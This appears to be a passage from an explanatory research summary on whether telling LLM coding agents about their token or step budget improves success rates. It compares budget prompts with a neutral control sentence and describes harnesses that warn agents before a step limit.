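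Telling the agent about the cap did not help. With the cap in force, runs succeeded 53.5% of the time with no added sentence, 57.9% when the prompt stated the budget, and 60.7% when it instead contained a neutral sentence about the evaluation. Without the neutral sentence for comparison, the budget information would have seemed to cause the improvement. Updating the agent on its remaining tokens each turn made no difference either.

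These were small open models working on short functions, so agents that explore whole repositories might respond differently. Some harnesses already give such agents budget information. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes one that reports how many model calls remain each time the agent uses another tenth of its allowance. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a second model advises the coding agent. After step 100 of 150, the advising model is warned that the agent will lose any work it has not submitted by the limit, and is instructed to recommend submission if the agent has a plausible fix or is stuck in a loop.

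Such a warning gives the agent something specific to do before time runs out, unlike the budget sentence that Nabi and colleagues tested. It could also ask for a handoff report, since an agent that reaches a hard limit has no chance to write one. A count of remaining steps may also be easier to use than a count of tokens, because an agent can track its own steps. Nabi and colleagues suggest testing this next.
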